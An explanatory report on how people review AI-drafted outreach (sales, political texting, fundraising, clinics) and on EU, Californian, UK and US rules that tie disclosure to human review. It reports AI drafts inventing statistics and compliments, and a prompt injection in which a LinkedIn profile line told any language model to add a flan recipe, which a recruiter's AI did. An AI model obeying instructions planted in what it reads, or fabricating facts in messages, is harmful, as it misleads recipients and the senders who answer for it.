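# Human review of AI-generated outreach and its limits at scale

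## What is AI-generated outreach, and where does a person check it?

AI-generated outreach means personalised messages that an AI system wholly or mostly drafts and an organisation sends to people outside it. Companies use it to find customers, political campaigns to talk with voters, universities to ask graduates for donations, recruiters to approach candidates, and clinics to answer patients. The drafts come from large language models, which are programs that have learned to produce text from enormous amounts of existing text. The thousandth letter costs about as little to produce as the first, and each can be different.

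Often a person reviews the draft before it goes to the recipient. If a message cannot be sent until that person has acted on it, the process has a human in the loop. Many company policies and some laws require this, in the hope that someone with judgement will stop the bad messages. How much the reviewer can do depends a good deal on where in the process the check happens.

### The main kinds

Sales tools are the easiest to inspect because their makers publish the manuals. HubSpot's *Set up and use the prospecting agent*, last updated in September 2026, describes a typical one. An agent here is an AI system that can take actions, such as searching the web or sending mail, as well as produce text. HubSpot's agent monitors companies for signs that they might buy, finds people there to write to, drafts an email to each, and can send it from a salesperson's own address.

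In American political texting, a human writes and sends the first text in almost all cases, according to the Republican strategist Eric Wilson, quoted in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026). The AI takes over when the voter answers. Tom Carroll, who runs the texting company Convos, promises a response within 30 seconds in any language, which leaves little time for a person to check it before it goes out.

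Illinois Tech, a university in Chicago, uses an AI fundraiser called Scarlet that appears to donors as a computer-generated avatar. According to Vezner's article for the university, *Illinois Tech a Frontrunner in AI Fundraising*, Scarlet had engaged with a portfolio of 709 prospective donors and closed 28 gifts. The university tells donors that Scarlet is not a real person and lets them ask for a human instead.

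A LinkedIn feature for recruiters is more cautious. Social Media Today reported in May 2026 that it drafts a message to each suitable candidate from the job description and the candidate's profile. The recruiter reviews and edits each draft before sending it, and can send up to five per job.

In a clinic, the patient usually writes first through an online portal, perhaps about a rash or a test result. An AI system drafts an answer, and a doctor or nurse edits, discards or sends it.

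AI agents also send messages on their own account, or appear to. Kgomo's *When the Senders Are Machines* reproduces an email of 8 September 2026 about Caveat, Kgomo's publishing tool. It was signed by "Christopher", an AI agent on iLands, a platform whose agents can have their own email addresses. The email criticised how Caveat presented itself against its competitors, offered a paid memo on the subject within 72 hours, and disclosed that the sender was an AI. Kgomo could not tell from the text whether anyone had reviewed it, or even whether a person had decided to make contact.

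Unlike most of the recipients in these cases, the patient asked for an answer. So does anyone who fills in a company's contact form and, in a weaker sense, the voter who texts back. Vercel, which hosts websites, publishes a software template for contact forms in which the AI researches the enquirer, drafts a reply and posts it to the team's chat channel with buttons to approve or reject it. The reviewer can check that draft against the enquirer's question. When the sender picks a recipient who hasn't asked anything, the reviewer has to judge whether to send a message at all.

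This matters because most measurements of how people review AI drafts come from clinics. A clinician answering a patient has the patient's message and medical record, and has a professional duty to that patient. A salesperson approving a cold email (one to someone who has not been in touch) may know only what the software has collected about the recipient. That should make cold emails harder to judge, although the facts in them are usually simpler than medical ones.

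### Why it is not a mail merge

Organisations sent personalised bulk mail long before language models. A mail merge takes one template and fills its blanks, such as name and city, from a list. Whoever approves the template has in effect approved every copy. Errors can still come from the data, such as a surname in the first-name column or an old address.

A language model given the same list writes a new text for each person on it. LinkedIn (2024) offers recruiters a tool that drafts unique messages to as many as 25 candidates at once, and a recruiter who reads one of the 25 learns little about the other 24. Approving the instructions instead of the text doesn't help much either, because the same instructions can produce a sound email to one candidate and an email with an invented compliment to the next.

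Some senders have AI write only part of each email. *AI Emails That Work* (Suri, 2025), a guide from the sales software company Nooks, recommends this over letting the AI write whole emails. A person writes the template, and the model fills only the marked blanks, leaving a blank empty if it lacks the data. The reviewer then has only a few phrases to check, but still needs to check them. Suri's sample email, for example, congratulates the recipient on the recent growth of the company's sales team, which may not be true of the next company on the list.

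This makes the division of work in the political case look odd. The model writes the texts that vary from voter to voter, while a human writes the opening text, which is the part most like a mail merge, where one approval can cover many messages.

### One message from start to finish

A sales manager setting up HubSpot's tool chooses groups of companies to watch and the signals that count as interest: news of fresh funding, a product launch, or evidence that a company has been researching a relevant topic. When a company shows such a signal, the software looks for up to three people there who fit a chosen type of buyer. It can get their details from outside data suppliers such as ZoomInfo or Apollo.

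Next it gathers the seller's records on each person, which can include a year of form submissions, page views, calls, meetings, notes and email opens. It then drafts the email from these records and the manager's description of the product, using a preset tone or the company's own "brand voice".

Here the manager chooses between "Review before sending" and "Send automatically". With review on, the employee whose name will appear on the email gets a notification for each draft, but can turn these notifications off. A daily summary at 9 a.m. lists the drafts still waiting. With review off, the tool sends the email at the time within the permitted hours that has the highest open rate. In adaptive mode, the tool adjusts the next email according to what the recipient does.

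Products handle replies differently. Microsoft has built a sales agent that answers leads' questions, judges whether they intend to buy, and passes promising leads to a human seller.

By the time a reviewer opens a draft, the software has usually chosen its recipient and the personal facts in it. HubSpot users can step in earlier and approve suggested contacts one at a time, but they can also write rules that enrol contacts automatically, for example whenever someone views a certain page.

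### Where the person can stand

Between writing every word and reading none, there are several places to put a human being.

| Position | What the person does | What leaves unread |
|---|---|---|
| Writing with AI help | Writes the message and takes suggestions on wording | Nothing |
| Approving each draft | Releases, edits or rejects every message | Nothing, if the person really reads |
| Checking a sample | Reads some drafts from each batch | The rest of the batch |
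| Handling flagged drafts | Reads the drafts that software marks as doubtful | Every draft the software passes |
| Auditing afterwards | Reads messages that have already gone out | Everything, at the moment of sending |
| Nowhere | Sets goals and limits, and perhaps looks at results | Everything |

Only the top two rows involve a person in every message. Vendors' descriptions can make this unclear, since "human oversight" may refer to any row but the last. Givzey, the company behind Scarlet, also sells an AI fundraiser for bequests and similar gifts. In a press release, *As Planned Giving Departments Face a Capacity Crisis* (2026), it advertises that the product manages 1,000 prospects with 10 to 15 minutes of a manager's attention a week. Taken at face value, that is less than a second per prospect per week. The manager would have time to look at results or read a handful of letters, but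 not much else.

Avoiding review is sometimes close to the main purpose of the product. Microsoft aims its agent at lower-priority leads, which are too numerous for sellers to manage, and the agent can engage hundreds of them at once. In another document, Microsoft says the agent works with "minimal human oversight". If sellers had to read every draft, they would still have much of the work they bought the software to avoid.

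A person may review some of an AI agent's work but not its outreach. Kgomo gives the example of an email to the philosopher Toby Ord from "Sam Ellis", a sender that introduced itself as an AI agent and journalist. The email said that a human operator reviews decisions about publication. Kgomo points out that this does not mean a human had approved the email to Ord.

### What the reviewer is there to catch

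A fault is anything in a message that a competent reviewer with enough time would correct or stop. The most obvious kind is a false statement. Suri lists made-up statistics, fake events and wrong company details as typical of AI sales emails. A harmful omission is harder to spot because nothing on the screen is wrong. For example, a reply to a patient with chest pain might explain the medication correctly but fail to mention the emergency department. An accurate message can also go to the wrong person, such as someone with the same name as the intended recipient, or a donor's widow who receives a message addressed to the donor.

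A message may also breach the recipient's privacy by mentioning an illness or a web page they looked at. It may apply misleading pressure, such as an invented deadline or a made-up recommendation from a colleague. Its tone may be unsuitable, such as a breezy sales pitch to someone whose company has just announced layoffs.

Recipients can also provoke faults. Nathan Rifkin, whose company Scale to Win does texting for progressive campaigns, told Javaid that people can lead chatbots into saying "some pretty horrific things", which is a problem when the bot speaks in a candidate's voice. NDTV reported a milder case, in which Cameron Mattis, an executive at the payments company Stripe, put a line in his LinkedIn profile telling any language model to include a recipe for flan in its message. He then received a recruiter's message with a job opportunity and a flan recipe. Very likely nobody had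 read the message before it was sent.

Once a fault is defined, review can be measured in three ways. If 10 drafts in 100 contain a fault, the fault rate is 10%. If the reviewer corrects or stops 7 of those 10, the catch rate is 70%. The other 3 are sent with their faults and are called escaped faults.

Organisations check AI-generated outreach for different reasons: to avoid looking foolish, to protect recipients, who had no say in the process, and to ensure that a particular person can answer for mistakes. A measure that serves one of these purposes may not serve another. HubSpot limited cold emails to three per contact in 90 days where the contact had shown no interest, according to the May 2026 version of its *Set up and use the prospecting agent*, and gave the sender's reputation as the reason. It contradicted itself on whether users could override the limit. Such a rule benefits recipients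 only while their interests coincide with the sender's.

Accountability is the easiest of the three to satisfy on paper, because a name in a log is enough. The review behind that name can be nominal or substantive, though the reviewer presses the same button in both cases. Review is nominal when a person formally approves a message but lacks the time, information, skill or authority to change the outcome, or does not use them. An example is a salesperson who spends three seconds on each of 200 drafts at the end of the day. Review is substantive when a person examines what the message says and can correct or stop it, and does so in practice. For example, a recruiter might open the candidate's profile, notice that the draft praises a project somebody else ran, and remove the sentence.

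### How common it is

No one seems to have a good count of how much outreach AI drafts, let alone how much is sent without anyone reading it first. Existing figures measure related things.

Salesforce, which sells AI agents to sales teams, reports that 87% of sales organisations use some form of AI, including for forecasting and scoring leads as well as drafting emails. It also reports that 54% of sellers say they have used agents. Futurum Group's *AI Agents Take Center Stage*, which gives the sample as more than 4,000 sales professionals, instead reports that 54% of organisations already deploy agents, which is a different claim. In politics, Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025) cites a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants in which most members' firms already used AI regularly, but this too covers AI for any purpose. Javaid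 found it difficult to establish how many campaigns use AI to text voters.

Usage data from a model's maker measures behaviour more directly. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, found in its June report on economic use that 7% of work conversations with Claude produced an email draft, though many of those emails presumably went to colleagues. In its March report, Anthropic (2026) looked at traffic from businesses that build Claude into their own software. The share of that traffic used for sales and outreach automation, which includes drafting cold emails, at least doubled between November 2025 and February 2026, probably from a small base.

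The closest thing to a measurement of autonomous sending is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed nearly a million individual actions by AI agents. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The 73% is not a rate for outreach, because almost half the actions were software engineering and sales made up a few per cent at most. Anthropic also treats it as an upper bound, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. The two percentages do not show how many of the irreversible actions had a human in the loop.

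Vendors publish their own volumes, which show what a single sender says it can do. Suri gives a figure of more than 100,000 AI-generated emails a month for Nooks. Vector Political, a texting firm, told Javaid it had sent two and a half million texts in 2026 and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. If Wilson is right about who writes the opening texts, AI did not write a good part of that total. HubSpot's May 2026 manual set a limit of 1,000 agent emails a day. The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2025) counted more than a dozen colleges and universities in the pilot of Givzey's fundraiser.

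Staffing is another hint of the direction. In *Vercel's AI Sales Agent*, an investor's account, Tunguz (2025) reports that Vercel cut the team answering incoming sales enquiries from ten people to one in six weeks, while the share of enquiries that became sales held steady. Unlike recipients of unsolicited outreach, these enquirers had written to the company first.

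## When does the law ask for human review of a message, and what counts as review?

Very few laws require an organisation to have a person read an AI-generated message before sending it. More often, the law imposes another duty, usually to tell the recipient that an AI wrote the message, and lifts that duty if a person has reviewed the message first. A company can therefore comply without any review by labelling its messages as AI-written, but if it wants to avoid the label, it has a reason to review them, or at least to claim that it does.

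Some rules explicitly require human review or oversight. FINRA, the body that regulates American brokers, requires a senior employee to approve some mass communications to retail investors in advance. The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems, which cover some recruitment software, require human oversight of the system once they apply, but they don't require a person to read each message it produces. Ordinary spam law deals with consent and unsubscribing, and it applies the same way whether a person, a template or a language model wrote the email.

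The EU's AI Act, a California law on messages to patients and British data protection law can each exempt a sender from certain rules if a human is involved. They differ in which rules they lift and how much the reviewer has to do.

### What Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets transparency rules that have applied since 2 August 2026. The Act distinguishes providers, who develop an AI system and offer it under their own name, from deployers, who use one in their professional work. HubSpot is the provider of its prospecting agent, and a furniture maker that uses the agent to find customers is a deployer. A company that builds its own agent is both. A provider in Chicago has to comply if people in the EU receive what its system writes, unless it could not have foreseen that they would.

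The article contains four specific duties, but no general duty to label everything an AI produces. The law firm Bristows warns in *The European Commission's Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that people easily overstate the article's reach. One of the duties concerns emotion recognition and biometric systems, and the other three can affect outreach.

| Duty | Who owes it | Does human review lift it? |
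|---|---|---|
| Article 50(1): design the system so that people know they are dealing with an AI | Provider | Yes, for messages that people have properly reviewed and sent |
| Article 50(2): put a machine-readable mark in AI-generated content | Provider | No |
| Article 50(4): visibly label AI text published to inform the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | Yes, if someone also holds editorial responsibility |

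Most of the detail comes from guidelines annexed to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission said in July that they would apply once formally adopted, when all the translations were ready. Its web page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), now describes them as adopted and offers the translations. Breaking Article 50 itself can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms.

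### When an AI has to identify itself

Article 50(1) applies to AI systems that are meant to interact directly with people. The Commission describes interaction as a two-way exchange in which the person can give the system input and the system can respond. The interaction is direct when there is no human intermediary. The rule does not cover a customer service employee who uses an AI tool to help write to customers, because the customer interacts with the employee and only the employee interacts with the AI.

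On its own, that example would let a company avoid disclosure by assigning one employee to a thousand automated conversations and calling them all mediated. The European Commission therefore adds that the "mere possibility" for humans to intervene or review should not be used to avoid disclosure. Where a service mixes AI-generated and human answers, the AI-generated ones need disclosure unless they have been "properly reviewed and sent by humans as the main interlocutors". An interlocutor is the person one is corresponding with.

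So a "Review before sending" setting does not help the provider unless somebody uses it. The Commission does not explain in this part of the guidelines what proper use would involve.

The Commission's guidelines are stricter about AI agents. Providers must design an agent to disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. The tasks the Commission lists include "managing correspondence". If a provider cannot tell in advance whether an agent will deal with people, it must build the agent to identify itself wherever such contact is reasonably likely. "Christopher", the agent that wrote to Kgomo, disclosed that it was an AI. Under the guidelines, it would also have had to name the person it was acting for, if there was one.

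The Commission's examples of good disclosure include an AI label at the top of an agent's email. A line in the terms and conditions, an invisible watermark, or a signature that calls the sender an "assistant" is not enough by itself. One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough, with reminders in riskier settings such as health or financial advice. The agent must also disclose that it is an AI when someone asks.

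Article 50(1) makes an exception when it is obvious that a person is dealing with an AI, but this will be of little use to senders of outreach. The Commission limits the exception to cases where an average member of the audience would have almost no doubt. General awareness that chatbots exist does not count, and a well-written personal email gives the reader few clues that it came from an AI.

### What counts as review of published text

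Article 50(4) has the most careful definition of review in any of these laws, but it covers little outreach. A deployer must label AI-generated text that it publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as politics, public health or consumer safety. The label is unnecessary if the text has had human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it.

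Human review, for this purpose, is a "deliberate examination of the substance of the content" by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement, and it must at least include fact-checking. Editorial control is an alternative to human review if a responsible editor can approve, alter or reject the text on grounds of substance and exercises that control in practice.

The European Commission also lists what does not count as review: correcting spelling or grammar, having an editorial policy, checking the text with another AI system, or getting "cursory editorial approval" from someone who has not engaged with the content. In one of its examples, an AI system edits AI-generated articles and a human editor then looks over the grammar. The publisher has to label those articles.

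The exemption also ends if an AI makes substantive changes after the person has signed off, which can affect personalised mail. Suppose an editor approves a newsletter on pension reform, and software then rewrites its argument for each group of subscribers. Under the guidelines, every version needs a label because the editor approved only the original.

Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. The public must be able to find out who holds it and how to contact them. For example, an AI-generated storm warning qualifies for the exemption if a public official approves it before it goes out and the civil protection agency takes editorial responsibility for it.

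This is close to a legal definition of substantive review. The reviewer must pay attention to the content and have relevant knowledge, and editorial control also requires authority. The definition includes no minimum review time and no measure of whether the reviewer catches anything in practice.

The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) turns the definition into office procedure. Signatories other than established media commit to having a policy for human review or editorial control. The policy must give the name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility, and describe the staff and measures that ensure adequate review. It does not have to include a record of individual reviews, so a signatory can keep a complete file on its review process without any document showing that someone reviewed a particular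 text.

This definition doesn't apply to most outreach, because Article 50(4) covers only published text. A text counts as published if an indeterminate and fairly large number of unrelated people can read it, a test the Commission borrowed from EU court cases on broadcasting and copyright. The Commission gives private correspondence between people, including for professional purposes, as an example of unpublished text. Advertising is also mostly outside the rule, unless it makes claims about matters such as health, consumer safety or sustainability. Under Article 50(4), a political party has to label or review an AI-written page on pension reform that it posts, but not an email that makes the same argument to one voter.

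### Three kinds of outreach under the EU rules

Suppose a charity has an AI system write 50,000 different appeals and send them, without anyone reading them first, from an address that accepts no replies. The system cannot respond to anything the recipients do, so it does not seem to interact with them in the Commission's sense. Article 50(1) therefore does not seem to apply, and the recipients may never learn that an AI wrote the appeals.

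The guidelines give some support to the opposite conclusion. An interaction need not start with a human, and it can include AI content that elicits a human response, as an appeal is meant to do. The Commission also mentions the ability to write and send messages when explaining what makes an interaction direct. The charity still has the better argument, because the Commission expects an interactive system to be able to answer. But that argument is weaker if the same software could also handle replies and the charity has switched that feature off. Providers design one product for many customers, and few will want to rely on a customer having switched replies off.

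It is also uncertain whether the charity has "published" its appeals. Each letter has one addressee, which suggests correspondence, but "private, interpersonal correspondence" is a strange description of 50,000 letters that no person wrote. If the appeals concern a matter of public interest and differ only in a sentence or two, a regulator could reasonably say that the charity has published one text 50,000 times. The guidelines contain no example of personalised mass mail.

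**An agent that writes and answers messages**, such as Microsoft's sales agent, is the clearest case of what Article 50(1) is meant to cover. Its provider must build in the disclosure, which must reach the recipient no later than the first exchange.

Applying the rule becomes harder when a person reviews only part of the correspondence. Suppose a salesperson checks and sends the opening email, and the AI agent then handles the replies alone. The Commission requires disclosure for each AI-generated output that no human has properly reviewed and sent. The opening email could therefore go out under the salesperson's name without a label, while the next message would need one. The recipient would learn from the second email that the first had not really started a conversation with a colleague in the same trade. In American political texting, the same rule would require a label on the AI's first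 reply to the voter.

With LinkedIn's feature for recruiters, and at most clinics that use AI to draft replies, an employee reviews and sends each draft. This resembles the Commission's example of the customer service employee, so no disclosure is required if the employee has properly reviewed the message.

It is unclear what "properly" requires for emails. The Commission wrote its detailed definition of review for Article 50(4), and says that cursory approval cannot meet the conditions "for the purposes of this exception". A court could apply that definition to emails, in which case a salesperson would have to check the facts in each draft, such as whether the recipient's company has just raised money. A court could also decide that a private sales email needs less care than a published article, and that reading it through is enough. Until a court or regulator decides, nobody can say whether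 three seconds of attention legally counts as proper review, though it doesn't on any ordinary meaning of the word.

The phrase "sent by humans" is also unclear, because often an employee approves a message and software chooses when to send it. The employee has arguably sent the message, as a manager sends a letter by handing it to a secretary. American courts have debated the related question of whether a text message counts as automated if a person clicks to release it.

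It is also odd that Article 50(1) puts the duty on the provider when the deployer's staff do the review. A provider such as HubSpot can see whether a salesperson clicked "approve", but not whether they read the draft. A provider that wants to comply without labelling every message might well have its software drop the label whenever someone clicks "approve", and the legal consequence would then depend only on that click.

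### The mark that review does not remove

Article 50(2) requires providers to mark AI-generated text so that software can recognise it, whether or not a person reviews the text. This includes text that mixes human and AI writing. Standard editing, such as correcting grammar, is exempt, but rewriting that changes the style, structure and meaning is not. If an employee writes an email and has an AI fix the commas, the message is unmarked, but an AI draft that an employee reads carefully and approves is still marked.

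In practice the mark is a watermark, a statistical pattern in the choice of words that readers do not notice. The code of practice commits signatories to watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words) and exempts "very short text". Many cold emails are shorter than that. The European Commission accepts that watermarks are less reliable in shorter texts and, to compensate, lets providers restrict the detection tool to verified experts. The recipient of a sales email may therefore be unable to check it for a watermark. Providers whose systems were already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

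The watermark could still be useful to a regulator. If a company sends 10,000 watermarked emails in a day under four employees' names, without AI labels, an investigator has good reason to ask how those employees reviewed them.

### California's rule for messages to patients

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, is the law that most closely matches the clinical settings where researchers have measured review. It applies to health facilities, clinics and doctors' practices that use generative AI to produce messages to patients about their health. Each message must carry a disclaimer that AI generated it and clear instructions for reaching a human. The disclaimer must appear at the beginning of a letter or email, stay visible throughout an online chat, and be spoken at the start and end of a phone call.

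Neither requirement applies if a licensed or certified healthcare provider has "read and reviewed" the message. The statute defines artificial intelligence, healthcare provider and several other terms, but not "read and reviewed". The state's two medical boards, which can discipline doctors for breaking the law, do not appear to have defined the phrase either.

Since the legislature used two verbs, it presumably wanted something more than reading, but how much more is unclear. The law does not require the reviewer to open the patient's record, know the patient or specialise in the relevant field. It also sets no minimum review time and requires no log of reviews. It does specify the reviewer's status, so a nurse's review counts and an unlicensed receptionist's does not. The risk of losing a licence gives reviewers an incentive to take care, but in experiments doctors who read AI drafts have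 still missed many of the errors in them.

A careless review can leave a patient considerably worse off than no review. Suppose an AI draft tells someone with a new and serious symptom to wait for their next appointment, and a doctor approves it without really reading it. The patient gets this bad advice in the doctor's name, without the warning about its source and the number to call that an unreviewed message would have included.

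AB 3030 applies to little unsolicited outreach. It excludes administrative messages such as scheduling and billing, and it does not cover companies outside healthcare. A clinic's invitation to its diabetic patients to join a paid weight-loss programme is a borderline case, because it is a sales pitch that is also based on their health.

### Automated decisions in the UK and the EU

British law instead regulates decisions about people, and its rules depend on whether a human took part in them. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote these rules, which are part of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law. Wiggin's *Automated decision making ICO consults on guidance*, a law firm's summary, gives three conditions for the rules to apply: a system must be making a decision about a person, the decision must be significant, and it must be solely automated. A decision is significant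 if it has a legal effect or an effect of similar importance. It is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision", according to the wording quoted in Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms*.

When all three conditions hold, the organisation must tell the person about the decision and give them a way to comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene. These particular safeguards are not required if a human is meaningfully involved in the decision, so, as with Article 50, an organisation that involves a person has fewer other duties.

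The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives the fullest official account of what makes human involvement meaningful in its draft guidance of 31 March 2026, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (ICO, 2026). The consultation was due to close on 29 May (ICO consultation page, 2026). No final version appears to have been published by early December, and the ICO intends to withdraw the older guidance only when the new guidance is finished.

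Under the draft, involvement must be active, not token. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM some relaxations but no free pass* notes a new emphasis on the reviewer's ability: reviewers should be trained to understand the system's "logic, outputs, limitations, and risks". They must act before the organisation applies the decision to anyone, and occasional spot checks are not enough. This focus on understanding the system differs from the EU guidelines on published text, under which the reviewer should know the subject. A good reviewer of AI-generated outreach would need both kinds of knowledge, since someone who knows medicine but has never heard that language models invent things will look for the wrong errors.

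Hardly any outreach meets this test, however. The ICO reads "decision" broadly, so a system that picks whom to email may well be making a decision about each person. But receiving a sales email, or not receiving one, seldom has an effect comparable to losing a job or a loan. Article 22 of the EU's GDPR has a similar threshold, and the EU's data protection authorities said in their 2018 guidelines that targeted advertising usually falls below it. As an exception, they gave the example of a person in financial difficulty who repeatedly receives advertisements for high-interest loans.

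Context matters in Britain too. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports the ICO's example of a frozen bank account, which is an annoyance for some customers and a disaster for others. The ICO encourages organisations that cannot confidently tell the two groups apart to give everyone the safeguards. The same approach could apply to an AI system that decides which patients hear about a screening programme or which tenants hear about a hardship fund. People who never receive the message may lose a good deal, and someone reviewing drafts would not notice, because no draft is written for them.

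The rules are most likely to matter in recruitment. A recruiter's software may rank candidates, write to the top 20 and send rejections to the rest. A person who edits the rejections for tone has reviewed the messages but has taken no part in deciding whom to reject. The law would treat that person's involvement as meaningful only if they looked at the ranking and could change it.

SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* reports that the ICO concluded that many employers who automate recruitment are probably relying on solely automated decisions. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) likewise refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. These findings concern hiring decisions, not the review of outreach, but they show that organisations can include people in a process and still leave the decisions to software,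 even though the law has long required more than token involvement.

### Should review be a way out of disclosure?

The first argument for the exemption is that it encourages careful review. Many senders would rather not tell recipients that an AI wrote to them, because they expect fewer replies. If careful review lets them leave out the label, some of them will pay for it, and recipients will get better messages. If every AI-written message needed a label, a company that checks each email would have to send the same notice as a company that checks none, and would get no benefit under this law from the money it spent on review.

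Readers also stop noticing labels that appear everywhere, a problem the European Commission calls "banner blindness". As AI becomes involved in most business email, a universal label would soon tell readers very little. A label is more useful if it marks only the messages that no person has vouched for.

Another argument concerns authorship. Politicians have always signed letters that their staff wrote, and few people think each one should carry a disclaimer. On this view, what matters is that somebody has read the text and adopted it as their own. If a doctor examines an AI's draft, agrees with it and sends it, it is the doctor's advice.

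All of this depends on the review being real, but the law grants the same exemptions for nominal review as for substantive review, and nominal review is much faster. A salesperson who spends three seconds on each of 200 drafts a day finishes in ten minutes. At two minutes each, the same drafts would take six hours and forty minutes, which is most of a working day. An employer under competitive pressure can drift towards three-second reviews without being dishonest, by raising the number of drafts and leaving the review policy as it is.

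A strict definition of review would help, but it would be hard to enforce because the sender holds nearly all the evidence. AB 3030 doesn't require a record of reviews, and the EU code doesn't call for records of reviews of individual texts. Authorities will focus on whether signatories have followed the code, while companies that haven't signed it can expect more questions about how they comply. Anyone affected can complain to a regulator, but recipients who see no label have no particular reason to complain because they have no particular reason to think AI was involved.

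emailexpert, a website for the email industry, advises marketers to document the review process where they rely on the exemption. This is sensible advice, and better than the code requires if the documents include what reviewers changed or stopped. If they contain only the procedure and a list of approvals, they will look the same whether or not anyone was reading.

The exemption also makes the recipient less likely to catch a fault. A patient or customer who knows that an AI wrote a message may check it before acting on it, but may not if they believe a person wrote it. Losing this second check matters little when review has been careful. It matters more when review has been nominal, because the reviewer is more likely to have missed a fault and the recipient has no warning that an AI wrote the message.

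Excellent review serves recipients who care about accuracy, but others want disclosure so they can know whether the sender actually thought about them. A graduate who receives a warm letter from the university's president, recalling a seminar they once took, may give partly because somebody seems to have remembered. That impression is false even if a fundraiser has verified every fact in the letter. The comparison with politicians' letters is weaker here because an aide who writes a personal letter has at least spent some time on the recipient.

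On balance, the exemption is easier to defend in a clinic than in a sales office, because a doctor has a licence at stake and the patient mostly wants correct advice, whereas a salesperson has a quota and the recipient never asked for the email. The EU's strict definition of review protects readers of published articles but covers neither of these cases, so the recipient of a cold email has to rely on the word "properly".

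Lawmakers could also stop treating the label and the review as alternatives. A sender could state that an AI drafted the message and that a named employee checked it, which would give recipients someone to write to if the check failed. Nothing in Article 50 or AB 3030 prevents this. If review no longer replaced the label, senders would lose the reward for claiming a review that never took place, but they would also lose one of the few legal incentives to carry out a real one.

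## What separates real review from pressing approve?

American political campaigns faced this question before AI wrote any of their messages. In peer-to-peer texting, software prepares thousands of nearly identical texts and a person presses "send" for each one. Critics said the person was there only to get round a law on automatic dialling.

### Peer-to-peer texting

Bernie Sanders's 2016 presidential campaign was the first to use the method at scale. *US election* (Stanley-Becker, 2020) describes how volunteers worked on his next campaign. A volunteer requested a set of messages, usually 500 to 750, and pressed "send" on each. The campaign supplied the script, and the software filled in the names and hid the phone numbers. The volunteer then answered any replies. Amiebrooke Miller, a volunteer who managed a boutique in Des Moines, texted with voters about medical hardship and college debt.

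The first stage could go very fast. The National Consumer Law Center's *Notice of Ex Parte Presentation* (2019), a letter to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), quoted a vendor that promised 3,000 texts an hour per agent, or one every 1.2 seconds. That is an advertised best case, and volunteers could be much slower in practice. Time reported that about a dozen volunteers at a 2018 session in California sent 10,000 texts in less than an hour, which is more than 800 each, or roughly one every four seconds.

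The campaigns had a legal reason to have a volunteer press "send" for each text. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 bans using an "autodialer" to call or text mobile phones without the recipient's consent, except in an emergency. Penalties run up to $1,500 per call or text, so 10,000 unlawful texts could cost $15 million. The Act defines an autodialer as equipment that can store or produce phone numbers using a random or sequential number generator, and dial them. The FCC had long held that an autodialer's basic function was to dial without human intervention, and in 2016 it advised that only manually placed texts were allowed without consent. With a volunteer pressing "send" each time, a campaign could argue that it had placed its texts manually.

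In 2018 the P2P Alliance, a coalition of texting companies and their customers, asked the FCC to confirm this. One of the agency's bureaus largely did so on 25 June 2020. Under the FCC's *Declaratory Ruling* (2020), whether a system is an autodialer depends on whether it can send a text without a person "actively and affirmatively manually dialing each one", not on how many texts it sends. The bureau did not clear any particular product, because it lacked the facts to confirm that any worked as the Alliance claimed. It also left open what "manually dialing" meant, as the law firm Wiley Rein noted in its *TCPA Update*.

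Consumer groups had urged the FCC to refuse. In its 2019 letter, the National Consumer Law Center called the human involvement "so vanishingly small as to be meaningless" and argued that companies had added it only to avoid asking for consent. As far as the groups could tell, the sender did not choose the words, the timing or the recipient. The Alliance countered that senders could edit the script or write their own text. The bureau rejected the charge of evasion, reasoning that the Act restricts autodialers, so a sender who doesn't use one isn't evading it.

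The groups appealed to the full commission. The National Consumer Law Center's *Application for Review of Action Taken Pursuant to Delegated Authority* (2020) relied on *Duran v. La Boom Disco*, a federal appeals court decision from earlier that year. The court had held that clicking "send" in a texting program tells the system to dial but is not itself dialling. It reasoned that every dialling system has a switch that somebody must press, so if any click counted as human intervention, hardly any system would be automatic. The same could be said of an "approve" button on an AI draft, since pressing it does not show that somebody made a decision.

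In April 2021 the Supreme Court made most of this argument irrelevant by ruling unanimously in *Facebook v. Duguid* that equipment is an autodialer only if it uses a random or sequential number generator. Shanor's *Supreme Court sides with Facebook in narrowing the federal robocall ban* explains that the Act therefore does not ban newer technology that texts chosen people from a database. Campaigns text voters from lists, so they can generally stay outside the federal autodialer ban whether or not a volunteer presses "send".

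Later decisions have weakened the rules further, including two described in WilmerHale's *Seventh Circuit Rules that Text Messages are not Telephone Calls* (2026). In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held that courts are not bound by the FCC's interpretations of the Act, which include the 2020 ruling. In July 2026, a federal appeals court held in *Steidinger v. Blackstone Medical Services* that the Act's private right to sue over do-not-call violations does not cover texts. That decision binds courts in only three states, covers only one provision of the Act, and does not affect state laws, some of which explicitly cover texts.

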